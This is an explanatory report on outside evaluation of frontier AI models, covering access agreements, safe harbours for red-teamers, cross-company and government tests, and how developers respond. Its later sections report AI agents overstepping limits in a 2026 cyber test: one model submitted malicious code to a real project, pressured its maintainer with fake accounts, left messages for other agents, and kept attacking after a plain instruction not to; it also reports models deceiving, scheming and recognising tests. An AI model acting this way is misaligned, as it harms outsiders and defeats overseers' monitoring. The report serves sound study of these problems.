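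OpenAI's arrangements with Transluce are narrower than Anthropic's with METR. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It can ask for more during the work, and will report what it requested and whether OpenAI agreed. Disputes can go to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee, which has authority over the company, will also receive the full report without redactions, even if the public doesn't. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027.

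Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models. This restriction matters because the public has no other way to test these models, and they can be dangerous before release. For example, the models that broke into Hugging Face included an internal prototype. If Transluce found a similar problem in an internal-only model, the board committee would learn of it, but Transluce would have to leave it out of the public report.

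Apollo Research has accepted an unusual rule that it can't publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system had been off for a weekend, Apollo could publish this only if the system's logs showed it or OpenAI confirmed it. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could disclose the refusal and explain how that limited its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI against gossip and misunderstandings, but it also makes information that only staff can provide hard to use.

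Goodfire's work is closer to consulting than to assessment. Its researchers will study the inside of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's staff improve them. Mowshowitz makes the same comparison and relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The research is no less valuable for this, but the other three are better sources of independent judgement about OpenAI.

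Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots but argues that they fall short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September, which was to match Anthropic's commitment to employee-level access. He is right on the published terms, but OpenAI could still keep the promise by widening the agreements after the pilots.

### Two yardsticks: AEF-1 and the open letter

The AI Evaluator Forum publishes AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. It requires "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated" (quoted by Charnock and colleagues), so the access an evaluator needs depends on what it is evaluating. Transluce, for example, needs test records to judge OpenAI's alignment tests, and might gain nothing from being able to retrain a model. The wording is still open to dispute, and Charnock and colleagues point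 out that it doesn't specify when an evaluator needs each kind of access. AEF-1 may be most useful as a common format for disclosure. Transluce will use it to document the conditions it worked under, which will make its pilot easier to compare with others.

AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, demands more. It came out on 18 September, before either company had announced its arrangement with METR. The signatories include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and academics with no obvious stake, but also staff of Transluce, METR and SecureBio, whose organisations would get more work if companies met these conditions.

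The letter's first condition is independence. Companies should not own or govern their evaluators or do other significant business with them, and no payment should depend on the findings. Accenture has trouble meeting this condition. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. An unfavourable assessment could damage a valuable business relationship. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic counts Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI as an advantage. Accenture may have that knowledge, but it comes from the kind of business that creates the conflict.

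The signatories also want several evaluators with different expertise, and both companies have arranged this. The signatories would allow redactions only for a limited time, and only to protect such things as intellectual property, customers' information, privacy and security. Transluce's agreement allows more, since OpenAI can ask it to remove "other non-public information", which might cover almost anything an evaluator learns inside the company. The ban on results about internal-only models is more restrictive still. But Transluce does have a direct route to the board committee, as the letter recommends.

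Evaluators also need protection from retaliation, including lawsuits, when they reach unflattering conclusions, and funding that will continue after a bad report. An evaluator that can publish freely may still worry that the company won't invite it back.

Finally, the letter calls for companies to give outside evaluators the same access as their own highly privileged employees, except to the data of customers and other third parties. Anthropic's agreement with METR comes closest to this. The agreement also excludes model architecture, which the letter's exceptions don't cover, but in practice this may matter less than whether staff speak openly. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues who work on alignment.

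Some critics think even the best of these contracts can't do what the companies want them to. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, too many social ties to AI companies, and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR discloses these ties, and that it works in a building that also hosts AI company staff; an accountant with friendships that close would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

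METR has nevertheless published findings unfavorable to Anthropic, including criticism of the February risk report, so the ties haven't silenced it. The objection about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. METR can tell the public what it sees while it has access, but Anthropic can end that access, whereas a bank can't remove its examiners.

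### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

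The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he said that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what information was shared and what the policies allowed. A company may have good reason to dismiss someone who shares secrets carelessly, even with a trusted partner. But employees who saw three colleagues lose their jobs in a dispute like this may become more guarded with outside evaluators, whether or not the company intended that. Evaluators would then learn less from their interviews, even if their contract still gave them the same access.

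The developer could tell its staff in writing which topics they may discuss with an evaluator, which they must clear first, and whom to ask when unsure. A clear rule like this would give researchers who followed it a defence, and give the company firmer grounds for acting against anyone who ignored it. OpenAI's November agreements make such a rule more urgent because they give evaluators access to researchers and engineers. Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers consider the conditions of those agreements unacceptable.

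### Researchers with no invitation

Most people who look for flaws in AI models have no agreement with the developer. They may be academics, journalists or hobbyists, and they use ordinary accounts. The usual terms of use forbid attempts to get around a model's safeguards or obtain dangerous material, but red teaming requires such attempts. A developer's automatic systems can't easily tell a researcher from a criminal, because both may send the same prompt.

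In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues warned that some researchers feared losing their accounts or facing legal action for doing tests or publishing the results. Companies choose who gets into their researcher access programmes, so they can favour people unlikely to embarrass them. A suspended account can end a project even if nobody goes to court. For example, a researcher who has compared one model's answers every week for six months can't go back and collect the weeks missed during a suspension.

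The paper proposes two protections. Under a legal safe harbour, developers would promise not to take legal action against good-faith safety research that follows rules for reporting flaws responsibly. Under a technical safe harbour, they would protect such researchers' accounts from suspension. An independent body such as a university could vet researchers in advance, and those who lost their accounts could appeal, so that developers would not have to judge their own critics.

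A criminal could abuse a safe harbour by claiming to be doing research. Vetting reduces that risk but favours people with institutional backing, who already have the best chance of an invitation. A tiered approach would be more sensible. Anyone who reports a flaw promptly and harms nobody could have legal protection, while only vetted people could run large numbers of dangerous prompts without losing their accounts.

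Existing law only partly protects outside evaluators. In 2022, the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people under the main anti-hacking law for good-faith security research. The policy doesn't stop a company from suing. It also may not apply to someone who tests whether a chatbot encourages self-harm, because that isn't a security flaw in the usual sense.

### What the EU Code of Practice requires

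The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must test models that could pose large-scale risks, and must also have qualified independent evaluators test them. A company can skip the outside tests if the model is similar to, and at least as safe as, one that has already been through the process. It can also skip them if it searched early for evaluators and found none suitable, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

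The Code calls for "appropriate" access, information and time but doesn't define the word precisely. Under the Code, it may mean best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative. In an unofficial interpretation, Charnock and colleagues match these terms to their own three levels, with "best practice" corresponding to black-box access and minimal information. If regulators accepted this interpretation, a company could meet the requirement for some models while giving evaluators little more than the ability to send prompts to the model.

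After release, signatories must also give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including its chain of thought, if it has one, and a version with as few safeguards as possible. Under the Code's limited safe harbour, the company may not sue these evaluators or cut off their access because of their tests or what they publish, as long as they meet conditions such as not misusing users' data or endangering the public. The company can normally delay publication for no more than 30 business days after learning of the findings.

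That time limit is clearer than the delay terms in OpenAI's pilots, and the ban on retaliation gives evaluators some of what the open letter demands. But the protection covers only evaluators the company has accepted under its own published criteria, so a student who finds a dangerous flaw through an ordinary account still depends on the company's goodwill.

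## How do rival companies and governments test models together?

A rival developer has the staff, software and computing power to test a frontier model thoroughly, which many other outsiders lack, but it also has a commercial interest in the result. Anthropic and OpenAI still tested each other's models in the summer of 2025. Government institutes have run joint tests since 2024, and one of them has opened testing to the public. After a government test went wrong in July 2026, the institute and the model's developer investigated the failure together.

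### Anthropic and OpenAI exchange tests

OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models, and both published their findings in August 2025. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with its own GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some safeguards outside their models that would have interfered with the tests.

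OpenAI tested whether Anthropic's models obey an operator's instructions when a user contradicts them, resist jailbreaks (tricks for getting forbidden content), invent facts, or scheme, for example by breaking a promise and lying about it. Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for sycophancy, whistleblowing, self-preservation, help with misuse, and abilities that could undermine safety testing, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*.

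Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reported that neither company's models appeared seriously misaligned. OpenAI's o3 behaved most robustly, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse. In OpenAI's tests, the Claude models followed the operator's instructions best but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest scheming rates, and the two companies' models barely differed overall.

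Some of the most useful findings were about how the models failed, because two models with the same score can need different fixes. In one test, OpenAI told each model to act as a maths tutor and not give away the answer, then tried to persuade it to reveal the answer. o3 was more likely to give in to an appeal to authority or kindness, such as a request to help a blind learner. Sonnet 4 resisted those appeals but was more likely to give in to a claim that the tutoring rules had changed.

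When o3 planned to lie, it typically wrote this plainly in its reasoning, whereas Opus 4 often deceived without using the language of deception. A monitor that searches the reasoning for admissions would catch more of o3's lies, even if both models lied equally often.

### Why the two companies' scores are hard to compare

OpenAI's red-teamers had written the conversations for one of the instruction tests by looking for weaknesses in particular OpenAI models. OpenAI expected Claude to do well on the same conversations because they weren't tailored to its weaknesses, and both Claude models scored higher than o3. Most of the scheming tests had a similar bias, because OpenAI had developed them against its smaller reasoning models.

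The products also differ in how they take instructions. OpenAI's models accept a "developer message", which lets a business give instructions that outrank the user's. Claude had no equivalent, so OpenAI left the message out of the tutor comparison. With the message included, o3 scored above 0.98 out of 1 and GPT-4.1 rose to above 0.75. Using the same setup for both companies' models therefore understated how well OpenAI's would follow a business's rules in practice.

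Automatic marking caused more trouble. One jailbreak test used 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 variations. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini, but after reading many of the answers, OpenAI attributed most of that gap to marking errors. For example, when a user posing as a landlord asked how to hide discrimination against tenants, Sonnet 4 refused outright and passed, but Opus 4 explained how to choose tenants lawfully and was marked as failing.

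The scoring rule can magnify such errors because it counts only the 10% of attempts marked most harmful. Suppose a model answers all 1,200 prompts safely, but the marker wrongly scores 60 answers (5%) as completely harmful. If the final score is the average of the 120 worst-scoring answers, those 60 errors make up half of them, and the model gets 50% instead of 100%.

The tests for invented facts raised a different problem, deciding what counts as good behaviour. The Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions in these tests, while OpenAI's models nearly always tried to answer in the test of short factual questions. On that test, the ratio of right to wrong answers was about the same for o3 and both Claude models. Suppose one model answers 30 questions and gets 15 right, while another answers 96 and gets 48 right. The second gives over three times as many right answers,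 but also over three times as many wrong ones. Judging which is safer requires deciding how much harm a wrong answer does. OpenAI had also switched off web search. With it on, the questions are almost trivial for current models.

An average scheming rate can also hide where a model misbehaves. OpenAI ran each of 13 scheming scenarios 100 times. A model that schemed in 65% of runs of one scenario and never in the others would average 5%, as would one that schemed in 5% of runs of every scenario. OpenAI therefore also counted how many scenarios had scheming rates below certain thresholds.

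The models were already public, so the exercise came too late to affect their release. By the time the results appeared, OpenAI had launched GPT-5. OpenAI said that Anthropic's findings generally matched its existing research priorities, so the exercise may have produced few surprises. It valued Anthropic's more unusual scenarios, including those on whistleblowing, and wanted more standard software for future rounds. Anthropic later released Petri, which its *Alignment Science Blog* describes as an open-source tool that uses AI agents to create test environments for other models.

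The companies called the exercise a pilot, but neither appears to have published a second round. METR's 2026 exercise with four companies relied on an outside evaluator rather than rivals testing each other. Companies can also learn from a rival's failures without any agreement, as long as the rival describes what happened in enough detail. Anthropic has built tests that recreate parts of incidents other companies disclosed, including the break-in at Hugging Face, and run them on Claude.

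### Governments test across languages

Governments don't sell models, and they can test in languages that a developer may neglect. Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. In December 2025, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, coordinated by the UK, according to the British government's announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

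Some members describe the network's purpose differently. The British announcement emphasises public trust and internationally recognised methods. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that US participation aims to "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". Members with different political aims can still agree on how to run a test, which may be why much of their joint work has been on testing methods.

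The network's first joint test, in November 2024, used Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose public weights allowed each institute to run the same model. The institutes found that even small differences in method could affect the results. A second exercise, led by Singapore in early 2025, tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu, Farsi and Cantonese. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, and used both people and an AI model to mark the answers. The strength of the models' safeguards and the reliability of the AI marker both varied with the language and the kind of harm.

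Translation can change what a test measures. A request to forge an American tax form may make little sense in a literal Telugu translation, and a model that misinterprets it may give a harmless reply. The tester would record a safe answer, although the model might have helped forge an Indian form. In its exchange with Anthropic, OpenAI noticed that the Claude models resisted some attacks translated into less widely used languages, apparently because they did not understand the requests. That protection could disappear as a model gets better at the language.

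An AI marker's errors can create an apparent difference in safety between languages. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 10% of prompts in both English and Kiswahili. If the AI marker is right 98% of the time in English, it will report 11.6% of the answers as unsafe (0.10 × 0.98 + 0.90 × 0.02). If it is right 90% of the time in Kiswahili, it will report 18% (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.10). The institutes might then wrongly conclude that the model is less safe in Kiswahili. They could detect the error by having people mark a sample of answers in each language.

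A third exercise, in 2025, tested agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the work on cybersecurity. The institutes focused on problems of method rather than comparing models, because an agent's score depends so heavily on its settings. For example, an agent with a 30% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt has a 66% chance of solving it at least once in three attempts (1 − 0.7³), so two institutes could correctly publish 30% and 66% for the same agent.

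The network has since put some of these lessons into its written guidance and intends to work on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Singapore's institute has also published advice on testing a whole AI system, including both its results and how it reached them. France's institute advises evaluators with little money to decide first which results would change a decision, then start with light tests and look deeper only if those find something.

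### A public competition to break 22 models

Joint testing can also include people who aren't affiliated with any institution. In spring 2025, the UK's AISI backed a red-teaming competition run by Gray Swan. Nearly 2,000 people competed for more than $170,000 in prizes by trying to make AI agents break their rules, for example by revealing private data or making payments without permission. They made about 1.8 million attacks on 22 models in 44 scenarios.

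More than 60,000 attacks succeeded, or about 3% of attempts. Attackers can keep trying, and if each attempt had an independent 3% chance of success, about 76 attempts would give an attacker a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. The organisers later turned successful attacks into a benchmark, on which nearly all the agents broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts. Attacks that worked on one model often worked on others, and larger or more capable models were not reliably more robust.

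The 3% depends on who took part, how much they practised, and what the prizes rewarded, as well as on the models. Contestants will repeat a trick that works if they are paid for every success, but will move on after one success if they are paid only for each new rule they break. The figure would be a misleading estimate of how often ordinary users break these systems, because most users are not trying to.

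Crowds are good at finding ideas that few people would have. If each person has a 0.1% chance of thinking of a particular trick, a team of 10 experts has about a 1% chance of finding it, while a crowd of 2,000 has about an 86% chance. Prizes help because they attract skilled people who don't work for an evaluator and reward them for persisting with a difficult target.

But the 2,000 people won't find the trick if it depends on virology that none of them knows. Small expert teams can also use classified information, work with models whose safeguards are off, and judge whether a dangerous-sounding answer would work. Organisers can't safely give strangers the same access, so public competitions are suited to testing rules whose violations are easy to recognise and harmless in a simulation. An evaluator could use a crowd to find new ways past a safeguard, then ask vetted experts to test whether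 those methods also get the model to give useful help with something dangerous.

### The July 2026 test that reached real people

AISI's own cyber tests led to a different kind of cooperation. In July 2026, the institute ran seven models a total of 122 times on capture-the-flag exercises in two simulated networks. It had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters, as was standard in its cyber tests.

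In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

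The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July. Security staff noticed unusual data leaving the system on 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. General security monitoring caught the activity, because the institute had no system designed to watch this evaluation as it ran.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went out of scope in nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35 (3%). If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for Mythos 5 would be about 11% to 35%. But one agent left public messages offering to collaborate and instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. One run could therefore make misconduct in another more likely, so the true rate is even less certain than that range suggests.

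The institute accepted part of the responsibility. It had not told the agents to avoid acting against outsiders, and it had not reconsidered the risks of internet access quickly enough as models improved. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task seem unsolvable within scope. The mistake explains only some of the behaviour, because agents also went out of scope when the instructions were correct.

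### How the institute and Anthropic investigated

In its first statement, quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), Anthropic said the incident "underscores the need for a broader conversation" about how to evaluate agents safely. The company then examined whether something was wrong with its model.

A few researchers at each organisation could read the complete transcripts, while a larger group saw redacted versions. The teams discussed their findings as they worked but published separate reports on 23 October. These discussions made their conclusions less independent, but readers can still compare them. The institute is also sharing the transcripts with METR for a further review.

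In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether Mythos 5 had attacked the maintainer because it honestly believed that the maintainer was part of the simulation. During long tasks, software periodically condenses a model's earlier work into a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, added evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test, and restarted the task in a simulation with no internet access. If the attack was an honest mistake, such attacks should have become less common as the evidence grew.

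Once the researchers had added about four pieces of evidence, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it carried on attacking in every run observed, even with 16 pieces added. The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 30%, but any rate well above zero is worrying after such a plain instruction.

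Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it cited a project file meant for an AI coding assistant, although human programmers use such assistants too. All the clearly invalid reasons the researchers found supported the conclusion that let the model continue, a pattern they call "motivated reasoning". This evidence is suggestive, but the maintainer really was human, so the researchers may have been less likely to notice bad arguments for that conclusion.

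To see whether other models behaved similarly, the institute built 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios and tested eight models. It recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task, and the main reason each gave when it stopped before doing so.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | practical obstacles |
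| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | out of scope or harmful |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5 is more worrying because it mostly stopped when an attack looked too difficult, and a more capable model with the same tendency might go ahead. GPT-6 Astra's result is hard to interpret because in 89% of runs it wrote in its reasoning that the simulation was giving it fabricated results. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the institute had already tested Astra for the same behaviour before its public release and found that it attacked more often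 than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5.

### Where the two analyses differ

Both investigations found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model they tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the investigations differ on why newer Claude models did better. The models may have improved through better training, or they may have detected that they were being tested.

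The best evidence for better training is Anthropic's study of four other incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests arranged by the company. Anthropic found that biased reasoning had generally declined across its released models, and that training with more alignment exercises reduced it on a held-out test. In a simulation based on one of the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

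The institute's doubts come from the models' written reasoning. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of the 100-scenario runs, whereas the newer Claude models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. Better alignment and greater suspicion of being tested may both have contributed, and the published results can't show how much each did. Anthropic is also cautious about applying its simulated results to the real world.

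Each organisation had evidence that the other lacked. Anthropic could examine its training records and the activity inside its models, while the institute had no detailed information about training. The institute could test OpenAI's models alongside Anthropic's, which showed that both companies' models had the problem. It also had less reason than Anthropic to prefer the explanation that Anthropic's recent training deserved the credit.

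The institute's experiments still relied partly on Anthropic's technology. It ran its scenarios in Petri, with Claude Opus 5 directing the simulation, and Opus 5 was also one of the models it tested. If Claude models easily recognise simulations made by Opus 5, the institute would underestimate how often newer Claude models attack. Repeating some scenarios with another company's model directing the simulation would test this.

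Anthropic changed its mind about its own incidents after a longer investigation. In July, it had described three of them as closer to operational failures because Claude repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. It later said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude wrote. An outside investigator could make the same mistake, so a joint inquiry needs time for follow-up experiments as well as access to the transcripts.

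This cooperation remains voluntary. In *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, Jones (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had released the model without submitting it to the institute, the first time it had done so. The institute's October results for the model were encouraging but came after its release.

### Including Chinese experts

The international network does not include China, although Chinese developers such as DeepSeek also train powerful models. To help fill this gap in biology, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American security nonprofit, and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, have launched a working group with technical help from SecureBio. Its members design or run biological evaluations in China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States.

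The group will compare published methods, agree on terms, and propose the minimum that evaluators should report. According to NTI, it will also identify when results from different systems and settings are comparable, and distinguish evidence of a model's abilities from evidence of biological risk. It plans to publish its methodological findings and voluntary reporting rules. Without such rules, an official could compare a Chinese test in which the model had no web access to an American test in which it did, and mistake the effect of web access for a difference between the models.

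The plan does not require anyone to share a model, a private dataset or a detailed threat description, so experts from rival countries can take part without revealing much sensitive information. Without that material, the group won't check whether any laboratory's results are correct. Comparing published methods will help only with tests that laboratories are willing to describe, which may exclude the most sensitive ones. The group could go further by having laboratories in two countries test the same open-weight model with the same harmless biology questions. If their scores differed, they could look for the cause without exposing dangerous material or either country's unreleased models.

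## Do outside evaluators change what developers do?

Outside testing is useful for safety only if something happens after an evaluator reports a problem. The developer may fix the fault, revise a claim about risk, or delay or cancel a release. Even if it does none of these, the public may learn something it could not have learned otherwise.

### What would count as evidence?

Suppose an outside tester reports a trick that, in 30% of attempts, gets a chatbot to explain how to break into parked cars. Six months later, the trick works on the new version in 10% of attempts. Testing similar tricks that nobody reported can help show whether the report caused the drop. If their success rate fell from 30% to 12% over the same period, general improvements in training probably explain most of the change. If the reported trick stopped working but the similar ones still worked 30% of the time, the developer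 probably blocked that particular wording and left the weakness in place.

A revised risk claim is much easier to trace than a delayed release, because readers can compare dated versions of a document from before and after a review. To trace a delay, outsiders would need to know the original release date, who changed it and why, and usually only the company has those records. New public knowledge is the easiest effect to confirm, since anyone can check whether an evaluator's report contains facts that the developer left out of its own.

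A developer's own account is weak evidence for any of these effects. The company looks responsible if it credits outsiders with an improvement, but it may prefer to fix an embarrassing flaw quietly. It also may not know what it would have done without the outsiders' report, because its own staff are often working on the same problem.

This difficulty came up after the July 2026 incidents, in which Claude models took unauthorised actions on real systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes changes made over the following month. It attributes the incidents to poor operational security and to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had already described both model faults in earlier system cards, so AISI's test did not reveal them, though it may have made them more urgent. Anthropic had also by then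 found three other incidents itself.

### What the Belfer Center counted

The largest study of this question is *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard University's Belfer Center in November 2026. It covers 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, dating from March 2023 to August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

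The researchers classified 211 of these as adverse, meaning test results about an identifiable model or developer that pointed to a credible hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks. They then looked for company responses to the 179 findings that met their criteria for significant risk. They counted only specific and proportionate measures, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, that the company had publicly documented and explicitly attributed to the finding.

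By this definition, 154 of the 179 findings (86%) had no adequate response. The researchers also found documented effects on policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one involved binding action.

The 86% includes any problems that developers fixed without crediting the evaluator, so it isn't the share of findings they ignored. If they had fixed 100 of the 179 problems but credited the evaluator for only 25, the figure would be the same. Some reports were also recent, and a finding published in August 2026 had less than four months to draw a response before the study came out. The 25 successes may include fixes that didn't work, because the definition relies on the company's own documentation and doesn't require anyone to repeat the test.

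The study is good evidence that the public usually cannot tell whether developers act on outside findings. Developers could change this with little effort by publicly replying to each significant finding, even if only to disagree. The researchers go further and recommend formal procedures for response, repair, verification and follow-up, modelled on oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance.

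### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports several times, so readers can follow one evaluator and one developer over a year. The first review was METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In the pilot report, Anthropic argued that the risk of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 contributing to a catastrophe through their own harmful actions was very low but not negligible.

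In early 2026, Anthropic made the same kind of argument about Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) reviewed two versions of the report, received on 11 February and 3 March. It agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, but thought several supporting claims were weak without more analysis. Its main objection was that Anthropic's alignment tests might miss bad behaviour because the model could recognise them as tests. METR knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, and suspected there was more.

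METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report to match the March version. The two dated drafts, with a review of each, are good evidence that the report changed during the review, though they don't prove that METR's comments caused every change. METR advises readers to start with its review of the February version, which is sensible because a review of the corrected text alone wouldn't show the earlier mistakes.

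The review could not have delayed the release, because Opus 4.6 was already public. METR said it was more confident in its conclusion because the model had been in use for weeks without a major incident.

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report also covered the danger of AI automating research. It used a staff survey, which METR criticised for its small sample and a miscounted answer. METR added that the argument overlooked how much AI could speed up AI research before fully automating it. METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had not had other evidence, such as its own tests. METR then reviewed the section again, taking Anthropic's expected changes into account. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

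A similar disagreement followed Anthropic's next report, in August 2026. In October, Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models had been low as of July. But they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities rather than on the success of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

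The distinction matters because one reason will hold for longer than the other. A shop may have had no burglaries because its locks are good or because no skilled burglar has tried them. In the second case, the good record could end when a skilled burglar moves to town. Similarly, if Anthropic's models are safe mainly because they lack certain abilities, the case for their safety weakens with each more capable model.

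In the October review, the reviewers also disclosed that examples Anthropic had withheld from its public report led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. They wrote this relatively brief review from the internal report alone, before METR received its embedded access. They did not change any conclusions while Anthropic checked the text.

METR's effect on Anthropic's view of the risk is harder to determine. A blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company's rating for misalignment rose from "very low" to "low" after the February report. The change could be explained by METR's criticism of the earlier reasoning or by the more capable models Anthropic had built in the meantime, including Mythos 5. According to the same commentary, Anthropic retroactively worsened a rating for chemical and biological risks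 after disclosing a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers.

In November, METR said that Anthropic's models may have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. That possibility could matter more than agreement about the current risk, because such a threshold is meant to prompt precautions before the danger is high. But Anthropic sets the threshold and can change it, and its August *Risk Report* (2026) includes an updated one. METR's finding also concerned the models as of 15 July and came almost four months later, after Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1.

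The clearest effect on Anthropic's behaviour came from preparing material for METR rather than from anything METR wrote. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three cases of Claude gaining unauthorised access to real systems. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, it noticed a set the search had missed and found a fourth case there. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says the company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an automatic filter flagged, and the search found no further cases of similar or worse severity.

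This account comes from Anthropic, but it is more credible than most because it shows that the first search was inadequate. It also suggests that organizing records for outside reviewers can itself improve a company's work.

### The model OpenAI held back

OpenAI's own tests had a much larger effect on a release. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had abandoned a planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

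OpenAI's explanation is more believable than a company's claim that its model is safe, because the announcement was embarrassing and a delay can lose sales. Outsiders still can't check whether safety was the only reason. A company might also cancel a model because it was disappointing or expensive, and a high safety standard is a more flattering explanation.

Internal testers can examine a model early enough to stop its release, and they work for the people who make that decision. Outside evaluators depend on being invited in time. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first submitting it to AISI, for example, the institute had no chance to influence the release. Outsiders may still contribute to a decision like OpenAI's, since developers can adopt tests that outside researchers invented, but that influence is almost impossible to measure from public records.

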